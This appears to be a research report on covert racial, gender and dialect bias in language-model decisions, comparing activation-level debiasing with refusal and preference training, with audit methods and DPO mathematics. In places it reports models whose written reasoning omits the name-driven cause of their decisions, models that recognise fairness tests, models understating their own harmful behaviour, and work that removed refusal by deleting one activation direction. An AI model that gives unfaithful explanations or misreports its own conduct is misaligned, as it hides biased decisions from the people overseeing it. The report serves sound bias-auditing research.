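# Representation-level debiasing and refusal training compared: which reduces covert bias in language model decisions

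## Covert bias and the two places to intervene

Recruiting platforms now use large language models to screen job applicants, and researchers test them on loan applications and university admissions. Developers train these models not to voice prejudice, but a trained model can still treat two people differently when their files differ only in a name. Engineers can try to reduce this difference by changing the model's outputs or the way it represents race, gender or dialect internally.

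Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4 on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The ambiguous questions mention people from different groups but give too little information to choose between them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The model gave that answer 99.4% of the time, with a bias score of 0.61%, where zero means no bias.

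In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had the same model screen résumés for IT jobs at Meta. Their prompt included Meta's public description of its culture, an instruction not to discriminate, and a warning that more than 200 people were competing for 20 interviews. They submitted each résumé under different names and pronouns. One résumé, which listed twenty years in IT, an engineering degree and a largely military career, was accepted under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected under "Todd Baker". The model's written reasoning described Williams's skills as transferable but counted Baker's government background and dated résumé format against him. In this setting, Black and female candidates got interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the name and pronouns on 63 résumés, and the model's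 reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Anthropic had also tested names as cues before release, in open-ended questions about jobs, healthcare, financial advice and politics. Its evaluators saw some differences in treatment but no pattern of negative discrimination. The two results are compatible because a model can give everyone a good free-text answer but has to choose among candidates when interview slots are limited.

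### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias is prejudice that a model states or endorses when someone names a group and asks about it. Covert bias is different treatment triggered by an indirect cue, such as a name, a dialect or a college, without any prejudiced statement. BBQ's standard questions test for overt bias, while the interview gap is an example of covert bias. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues took these terms from social science and applied them to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). In social science, "covert racism" describes people who avoid racial language but still hold negative racial beliefs.

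Many papers write "explicit" and "implicit" instead. In psychology those words distinguish controlled from automatic thinking, and language models probably have nothing corresponding to either. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) treats the distinction in models mainly as a matter of whether the researcher asked directly or indirectly. This report uses "bias" as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) do in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, to mean any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not the shift is unfair.

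Some evidence falls between the two definitions. Arcuschin and colleagues added a single sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. The cue is direct because the application names the group, but the model states no prejudice. Results like this are therefore only indirect evidence about covert bias.

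Studies disagree on whether covert bias usually favours historically disadvantaged groups or works against them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models in early 2024 and found that their decisions mostly disadvantaged marginalised groups. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and people with Caucasian names for supervisor posts. Wherever Karvonen and Marks found a gap, it favoured Black and female candidates. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model favoured female-associated names and stereotypically white names. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, used profiles that state the group outright, across 177 occupations. The instruction-tuned models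 selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the different tasks. Bai and colleagues had models assign a better and a worse role between two people, while Karvonen and Marks had them judge one candidate at a time. Whatever the cause, anyone choosing a remedy first has to learn which group the gap favours, because a correction towards that group will widen it.

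One also cannot assume that there is a gap. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score CVs from 11 occupations and found no statistically significant effect of names on scores or ranks. However, when they ran the same CVs again, 29.6% of the top-five shortlist changed for Luna and 18.3% for Sol, which is enough noise to hide a small bias.

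### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google). Each layer updates the vector at every token using information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a loan application comes to carry information about the name, income and credit score. An activation is the vector at a given token and layer.

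After the final layer, the model converts the last activation into a score for every possible next token. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used these scores to get unambiguous decisions on mortgages. They allowed the model only two answers, A for approve and B for deny, and took the higher-scoring letter as its decision.

An attribute such as race can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. To find the direction, take many pairs of applications that match in everything but the name. At one layer, subtract the activation for the white-associated name from the activation for the Black-associated name, then average over all N pairs:

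d = (1/N) × Σ (h_Black − h_white)

Income, credit score and loan size are the same on both sides of a pair, so averaging leaves mostly the effect of the name. Suppose activations had just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for one group and (1, 1) for the other. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number encodes the group. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them. Multiplying a new activation by d entry by entry and adding the products gives its position along d. Saying that race "is a direction" means that this single sum tracks race across many different texts.

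A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and predict one group if the total passes a threshold. A researcher trains the probe on one layer's activations for examples whose group is known, then tests it on other examples. If it does better than chance, the attribute is readable at that layer, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses the attribute in its decision.

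### How a pre-trained model becomes an instruction-tuned one

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but does not reliably carry out tasks. When Tripathy and Buckmann gave their mortgage files to the pre-trained version of Gemma-3-12B, it approved every application regardless of credit score. They suspect it did so because the letter A, which stood for approval, is more common than B in its training text. The instruction-tuned version approved more applicants as credit scores rose, as a lender would expect.

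The difference comes from further training, known as post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents a family of openly published models, describes a typical order. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference tuning follows, here by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a better and a worse answer to each prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The last phase is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The successor paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the same order. Many earlier models, including GPT-4 and most of the others that Bai and colleagues tested, went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements of answers supply the reward.

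Developers can train a model to refuse at any stage where someone chooses the answers. They can write a polite refusal as the sample answer to a hateful request, or mark the refusal as the better of two replies. Gemma, for example, declines when asked openly to deny mortgages to Black applicants.

### The two families of remedy

Output-level training, which includes refusal training and preference training, rewards a model for certain responses or trains it to imitate them. The developer specifies which text should become more likely, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights in whatever way achieves that. An example in which the model declines to rank ethnic groups by intelligence teaches it how to respond to that request. The example doesn't involve résumés, so it can affect résumé screening only through generalisation.

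Representation-level methods act on the demographic signal itself. A researcher finds the direction for race or gender and intervenes on it, usually while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks describe several such edits. One adds a multiple of the direction to push activations towards one group, which is a form of activation steering. Another removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, and a third moves that part to a neutral value halfway between the two groups' averages. The last two are close to concept erasure, which aims to prevent a classifier from reading the attribute. Edits of this kind can change decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along a direction for expertise at the last token of a hiring prompt changed the hiring rate in every model tested.

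Both families of methods change a model's internal processing. Output-level training does so by changing the weights, which determine the activations. Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-32B before and after post-training, measuring at each layer how far a stated group pushed the hiring decision up or down. Post-training made almost no difference in the early layers, but by the final layer it had shifted the contribution of being Black by +0.440, of being female by +0.267, and of being disabled by −0.083. Refusal also depends on the activations. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work that stopped models from refusing by removing one direction from their activations.

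Output-level training sets a target for the model's responses without constraining the activations that produce them, while a representation-level method sets a target for the activations and constrains the responses only indirectly. Either can therefore meet its target without removing bias from the model's decisions. A model may learn to refuse every request for a stereotype while its screening decisions still depend on names, and an edit may erase a direction in the activations that those decisions never depended on.

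Output-level training could target covert bias directly if developers rewarded the same decision on both versions of a résumé instead of rewarding refusals. Access also limits the choice of method, because outsiders can reach a model's activations only if its weights are open. Karvonen and Marks therefore measured gaps in Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini but applied their internal edit only to open-weight models.

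### What a remedy has to change

Either family of methods can be judged by how it changes decisions on matched pairs, which are two inputs identical except for the cue that signals a person's group. The decision gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the two sides' rates of favourable decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through the instruction-tuned Gemma. It approved 12 applications only under the white-associated name and 10 only under the Black-associated one, so the gap was 2 in 1,500, or 0.13 points.

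A change in what the model says about groups or about itself is a poor substitute for that number. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, and on the evaluation of discriminatory decisions it was −0.11. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than much smaller models. Models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. These correlations were calculated across situations within one model, not across versions of a model before and after training, so some kinds of training might still change statements and decisions together, but this would have to be shown case by case.

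Benchmarks that name the group can miss covert bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced BBQ's group labels with indirect cues, and all eight open-weight models showed more bias on ambiguous questions. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 rejected the claim that women are bad at managing people, but then tended to pick Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. Hofmann and colleagues found that human-feedback training widened a similar gap between overt and covert bias when the cue was dialect.

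Activations alone don't show how a model will decide either. In the mortgage experiment, the average difference in activations between Black-associated and white-associated applications grew through nearly all of Gemma's layers, while approvals for the two groups stayed about equal. Tripathy and Buckmann consider the remaining difference in activations a hazard because they found system prompts that produced a decision gap without asking for racial bias. A decision gap of 0.13 points therefore applies only to the prompt under which it was measured, and a lender who changes the prompt has to measure again.

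## Measuring covert bias in decisions

Auditors of language models took their basic design from field experiments on hiring. In the best known, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names that signaled race. Because the researchers decided which name went on which résumé, they could attribute a difference in callbacks to the names. An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so a field experiment usually has to compare averages. A language model carries nothing over between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the two decisions directly.

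The procedure's five steps are to choose a decision, choose a cue, build the matched pairs, get a clear decision on every file, and compute the gap.

### Building the pairs

Measuring covert bias requires a decision with a favourable and an unfavourable outcome. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) uses two simple tasks of this kind. In the admissions task, a model receives an applicant's name, university, grade average, and number of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters, and must answer yes or no. The hiring task uses a job, years of experience, a degree and referrals instead. Nguyen and Tan drew the values at random, so they could test 10,000 profiles in each run, but each profile contains much less information than a real application. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés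 from IT workers, a far smaller sample but closer to what a recruiter would upload.

Names are the most common cue, but they are imprecise. *ImplicitBBQ* points out that they are poor signals of age or wealth, and that one name can carry several signals at once. The name Sameer, for example, suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. One precaution is to use names whose associations other researchers have validated, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

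Employers sometimes remove names from applications, so auditors also need cues that remain without them. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's company description in the prompt, Gemma-3-12B accepted the candidates from historically Black colleges 7.6 percentage points more often. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this gap is weaker evidence about race than a gap between names. Their best evidence that race played a part is that an internal edit to the model, derived from names, also shrank the college gap.

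Both sides of the comparison must contain the same applications, which is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, applications with Black-associated names seemed to score 0.32 points lower when the instructions changed. However, the two groups' names were on different applications. On the applications shared by both groups, the effect was 0.01 points.

An auditor can get a clear decision by ending the prompt with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". Reading the probability the model gives each answer is more sensitive, because a name can lower the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the decision. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) recommends reading probabilities and swapping the order of the options. Swapping helps because some models favour a position or a letter, as the pre-trained Gemma seemed to do with A.

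The last step is to subtract one group's acceptance rate from the other's. Under one of Karvonen and Marks's prompts, Gemma-3-12B accepted 43.2% of candidates with white-associated names and 55.9% of those with Black-associated names. Each of the 111 résumés had a male and a female version, so these rates represent 96 and 124 acceptances out of 222, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. An auditor should also count how many decisions changed in each direction, because the changes can cancel out, as they almost did in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test. Karvonen and Marks used McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, to check whether a gap could be due to chance.

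### Matched guise probing for dialect

Dialect is harder for an auditor to vary than a name because it affects everything a person writes. Sociolinguists faced the same problem with speech and developed the matched guise technique around 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages, often by the same speaker, and judge the speaker's character from each. If the judgements differ, the dialect or language is probably the cause.

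Hofmann and colleagues adapted this to language models and called it matched guise probing. They take two texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. Each text goes into a template such as "A person who says [text] is", and the researchers compare how probable the model finds a given next word, such as "lazy". Over N pairs, the score for a word is the average log ratio:

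q = (1/N) × Σ log [ P(word | African American English) / P(word | Standard American English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first text and 0.01 after the second, the ratio is 2 and the score, its natural logarithm, is 0.69. A positive score means the model links the word more strongly to African American English. The model doesn't have to write the word, so the method can pick up associations that never appear in its answers. An auditor can measure decisions by comparing jobs or verdicts instead of adjectives, as Hofmann and colleagues did for employment and criminal judgements.

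The quality of the pairs limits the method. One widely used set has 2,019 tweets in African American English, which paid annotators rewrote in Standard American English. In one pair, "He up stairs right now" became "He is upstairs right now". The annotators also changed "nite nite" to "Night night" and added punctuation, so a model that rates the original as less sophisticated may be reacting partly to informal spelling.

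### BiasScore

A decision gap compares two groups. For four, Nguyen and Tan use a measure called BiasScore. They run each profile once with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name, and record each decision as 1 for yes or 0 for no. They then take the standard deviation of the four decisions, average it over all N profiles and multiply by 100:

BiasScore = 100 × (1/N) × Σ σ(decisions on profile i across races)

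Suppose a model makes the same decision on all four versions of 80 out of 100 profiles. Each of those 80 has a standard deviation of 0. On each of the other 20, the model accepts three versions and rejects one. The mean of 1, 1, 1 and 0 is 0.75, the variance is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. The score is 100 times the mean standard deviation across all profiles, which is 100 × (20 × 0.433) / 100, or about 8.7. A model that accepts two versions and rejects two on every profile gets the maximum score of 50.

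BiasScore measures how much decisions vary with race, but not which group they disadvantage. If the model rejected only the Black version of all 20 profiles, the gap between Black and white applicants would be 20 points. If it rejected only the Black version of ten profiles and only the white version of the other ten, the gap would be zero. BiasScore would be 8.7 in both cases. The score also can't go below zero, so random changes between runs push it up even when the model has no preference between groups.

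A low BiasScore can also come from a useless model. On the admissions task, Gemma 2B scored 13.54. When Nguyen and Tan added a sentence to the prompt that rejected affirmative action, the score fell to 0.00 because Gemma rejected every applicant. LLaMA 3.2 3B also scored 0.00 on admissions under a different fairness instruction, but its acceptance rate rose by 47.69 points. Nguyen and Tan therefore report the change in average acceptance rate next to every BiasScore, and comparisons of remedies should do the same.

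### How the prompt changes the gap

Karvonen and Marks first tested models with short prompts like those in earlier studies. Each prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and no model had a race gap above 2 points when averaged over the four. The researchers then added Meta's name, office locations and public description of its culture to the prompts. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2.0 points to 11.6, and reached 14.9 under one of the four instructions.

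The tests of the commercial models also varied whether the model gave brief reasoning before its answer and whether the prompt told it to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The table gives the race gaps in percentage points, again averaged over the four instructions. All the gaps favour Black candidates.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
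| Meta description, yes or no | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Meta description, reasoning first | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Meta description, reasoning first, top-10% rule | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning removed the bias and the top-10% rule brought it back. The Gemini figures fit this well, but GPT-4o kept more than half of its gap when it reasoned, and the rule then added less than a point. The Claude column is harder to interpret because the first two rows come from Claude Sonnet 4 and the last two from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule.

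It is not clear why a company description has this effect. The gaps stayed about as large after the researchers deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's description, and gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. Part of the reason may be that the models became stricter. A name can only change a decision that is already close, and Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompts but only 40% with Meta's description. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because under one instruction Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 7.5 points with Meta's description while still accepting about 82% of candidates, close to its average on the simple prompts.

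A gap of a given size is also more serious when acceptance rates are low. Under the top-10% rule and one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates. The gap is only 6.3 points, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview.

A remedy that appears to work on a simple prompt may have had almost no bias to remove. An auditor should test with the prompt that the employer or lender will use, including the company text, selection rule and answer format.

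### Rating texts alone or side by side

Employers often ask a model to rank candidates instead of judging them one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this affects dialect bias. They used the 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked three models to rate each text from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models saw one text at a time in one condition and both versions together in the other.

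The differences are reported as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two ratings of a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each text on its own, all three scored the standard texts higher for articulation, with d between about 0.59 and 0.69. Effects on determination were below 0.2, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B three quarters of the traits had effects below 0.5.

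Most effects grew when the models saw both texts side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average. They had exceeded 0.5 on two thirds of the traits and now exceeded it on every trait except determination. On the five-point scale, DeepSeek-V3 rated the standard texts 3.31 on average for articulation and the African American English texts 1.83. GPT-4o mini's differences grew on most traits. For both models, the side-by-side differences grew further when the prompt also named the dialects.

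The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Two other LLaMA versions showed smaller effects than LLaMA-3.1-8B in side-by-side comparisons, which did not consistently increase their bias. Kondapally and colleagues also measured trait ratings, not decisions. A lower rating for articulation could keep someone from getting an interview, but they did not test this.

### Whether the audit could have found a gap

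Having a model compare people side by side can also hide bias. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 models distribute charitable aid. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favored Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they had to divide $10,000 among claimants who visibly differed in race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount in every case. Disparities appeared when the demographic difference was less obvious.

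Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same pattern in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of all applicants, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points.

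When four candidates had identical files and names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties on race don't show that the models recognised a test and behaved well. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, the models described both kinds as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. Identical files shown together therefore give no information about a model's preferences. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by giving the four candidates files of different quality and rotating the names across them. With this design, only 2% of the models' unprompted answers identified a fairness test.

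In these disguised rankings, the candidate at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one. If an auditor always listed one group first, this advantage would look like bias toward that group. Rotating the order of candidates prevents this error.

A finding of no bias is informative only to the extent that the audit could have detected bias, and *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) notes that résumé studies rarely check this. One way to check is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran reliably recovered planted differences of 0.25 rank positions or more, but not those of 0.05 or 0.10, which are about the size in dispute. A larger follow-up in hiring ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity benchmark, but the question remained open for lending and triage.

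This is the best evidence in this report that name-based gaps are small in current models, but it comes from minimal prompts, with reasoning switched off wherever possible. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with simple prompts. The newer models might still show a gap when a prompt contains a company description and a strict quota.

Auditors with access to a model's activations can also alter them and check whether its decisions change. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) shifted protected attributes inside models during four simulated decision tasks, and predictions changed substantially even where ordinary audits had found little or no bias. Such a result shows that a model's decisions can depend on the attribute, but auditors still need the decision gap on realistic files to measure how differently applicants fare.

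### Why stated reasoning is not enough

Reading a model's explanations can miss bias that running thousands of pairs reveals, though it would take less work. Wherever Karvonen and Marks had found a significant gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o, they searched the model's reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason, on the 63 résumés with changed decisions.

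The researchers changed the names on those résumés, so the model may have reacted to something about the name other than race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, manipulated race more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into thousands of features, to find a feature in two Gemma-2 models that responds to mentions of Black identity. They then strengthened that feature while the models processed 500 hospital notes and assessed whether each patient might become belligerent.

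The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The prompt asked for the patient's race first, and the steered models usually wrote that the patient was Black, but none of their explanations contained a racial term. In one case, the unsteered model answered "no" because the note gave no sign of risk, while the steered model answered "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication.

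A keyword search can miss an indirect reference, and strong steering is artificial. Models also sometimes mention the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion, so someone relying on its explanations would still have missed most of these cases. An explanation that mentions race can alert an auditor to a problem, but the absence of such a mention is not evidence that the decision didn't depend on race.

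### Counting refusals

Some models refuse to make a decision, and how an auditor counts these refusals can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model receives 100 matched pairs. It assesses all 100 applicants from group A and approves 60. It refuses to assess 30 applicants from group B and approves 42 of the remaining 70. If the auditor drops the refusals, both approval rates are 60% and there is no gap. If the auditor counts refusals as non-approvals, the rates are 60% and 42%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

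Many evaluations drop refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this removes by asking three small models about renting to, working with or helping American or North Korean people with mental health conditions. In the first set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of the 60 about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans. In a second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Some of the difference may reflect caution about sanctions instead of prejudice, but an audit that discards refusals can't detect the difference, whatever its cause.

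Scoring the refusals as ordinary text hid some of the bias, because a polite refusal contains no offensive words and most scoring tools rate it as unbiased. With one word list, answers about North Koreans scored as 2.16 times as biased as answers about Americans. When Kashif and colleagues included the refusals, the ratio fell to 1.95, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated. A text search can also miss refusals. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a search for the straight one missed them. Missing those twenty would have cut the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

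Question-answering benchmarks have a related problem. A model that always answers "Unknown" to *ImplicitBBQ*'s ambiguous questions receives a bias score of zero. That is reasonable when the question has no answer, but a lender has to approve or deny a loan, and a model's abstentions on a benchmark don't reveal which applicants it would favour.

Refusals also depend on the cue. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected over 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B on sensitive topics. Statements such as "I'm Black Male" raised refusal rates, while requests in African American English or Singaporean English brought them close to zero. An auditor who drops refusals and then compares overt with covert cues is therefore comparing different sets of questions. Kondapally and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.1-8B have a similar weakness. The model refused to rate about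 40% of the texts shown alone but 11% of the pairs shown side by side, and the researchers excluded refusals from both scores.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias among the remaining answers. They suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. For decisions, an auditor can also report the gap over all pairs, counting each refusal as whatever would happen to the applicant in practice. A refusal counts as a delay if a person reviews every file the model declines, and as a rejection if nobody does, because the applicant then gets no interview or loan.

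## What refusal and preference training change

Developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse and to make it helpful. These methods all change how likely the model is to give a particular answer, such as a refusal, to a given prompt.

### From sample refusals to preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. A developer takes a prompt, such as a request to rank ethnic groups by intelligence, and writes a sample answer that declines. The model assigns a probability p to each token in that answer, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which here is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens. If the model gives the token "can't" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss,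 then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many examples, the model also refuses similar requests that weren't in its training data, because they produce similar activations and pass through the same weights.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, so they don't have to write an answer for every prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained on the score alone can drift into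 strange text that scores well. To limit this, the developer subtracts a penalty, scaled by a number β, that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as aligning an "implicit reward". For the model that best balances reward against the penalty, the score of an answer equals β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A developer can put this expression in place of r in the formula above. The prompt term is the same for both answers and cancels out, which leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

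L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability of answer y after prompt x under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs.

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a polite refusal and halves the probability of a racist reply. The bracket becomes 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386. With β at 0.1, σ(0.139) is 0.535, so the loss falls to −log 0.535, or 0.626. Most of the change in the weights comes from pairs the model still gets wrong, because pairs it already separates well have little effect.

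Safety examples are a small part of this data. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) were fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations from the public Olmo 3 data, including 150,000 safety examples, and then trained with DPO on 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 safety examples. The researchers had varied the text about AI in the models' pre-training data, and the resulting differences in behaviour remained after this identical post-training. The differences were in alignment, not social bias, but they show that post-training on this scale doesn't overwrite everything a model learned earlier.

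### Why an ordinary application triggers no refusal

When a user openly asks Gemma to deny mortgages to Black applicants, the request resembles the harmful prompts in safety training. Trained refusals do not apply when the user asks for a routine judgement on a file with a name, an income and a credit score, because that request does not resemble those prompts and the helpful response is to give the judgement.

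Another limitation of preference pairs is that both answers respond to the same prompt (x in the DPO formula), whereas covert bias is a difference between the answers to two prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". A rater who sees only Baker's version has to choose between an acceptance and a rejection, either of which could be reasonable. The rater would need both versions to notice that the name made the difference, and an ordinary preference pair doesn't include both. Raters who lean towards one group can also teach the model to do so through their choices. Fine-tuning on paired scores, the subject of the next section, avoids the single-prompt limitation by using both versions.

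Naming a group may instead trigger favourable treatment. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had eleven Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and a group of human respondents rate the same short descriptions of people. In one task, both used a five-point scale to rate how likely a landlord would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower than those men, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" appeared often in post-training, where models learned not to react negatively to them.

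They present this as a hypothesis, and their check on it is weak. The tuned models still gave stereotyped answers on BBQ, which they treat as a less explicit test, but BBQ also names the groups. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, tuning lowered the bias score from 12.0 to 4.3 in Qwen3 8B but raised it from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. A base model that picks its answers almost at random would score near zero, so the rise in Llama may partly reflect better comprehension of the questions.

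Refusals can also hide preferences that a model still has. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found biased preferences behind refusals in every model family they tested.

### Dialect before and after human feedback

The best-known evidence that preference training misses covert bias concerns dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study that introduced matched guise probing, tested twelve models: four versions of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF. All twelve models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't describe current models.

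For employment, the researchers measured how strongly each model linked various occupations to the writer of a text. The models were less likely to link writers of African American English with jobs in general. The occupations they linked most weakly to the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most strongly included cook, soldier and guard.

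The criminal cases were hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a second set, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. T5 was the only exception, which the researchers traced to one of its four versions.

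Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. For each model, they looked at the five adjectives it linked most strongly to African Americans when the prompt named the group, and the five it linked most strongly to writers of African American English when the prompt didn't. Earlier studies had collected ratings of these adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

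| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Group named: top adjectives | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Group named: average rating | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only: top adjectives | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Dialect only: average rating | −1.15 | −1.03 |

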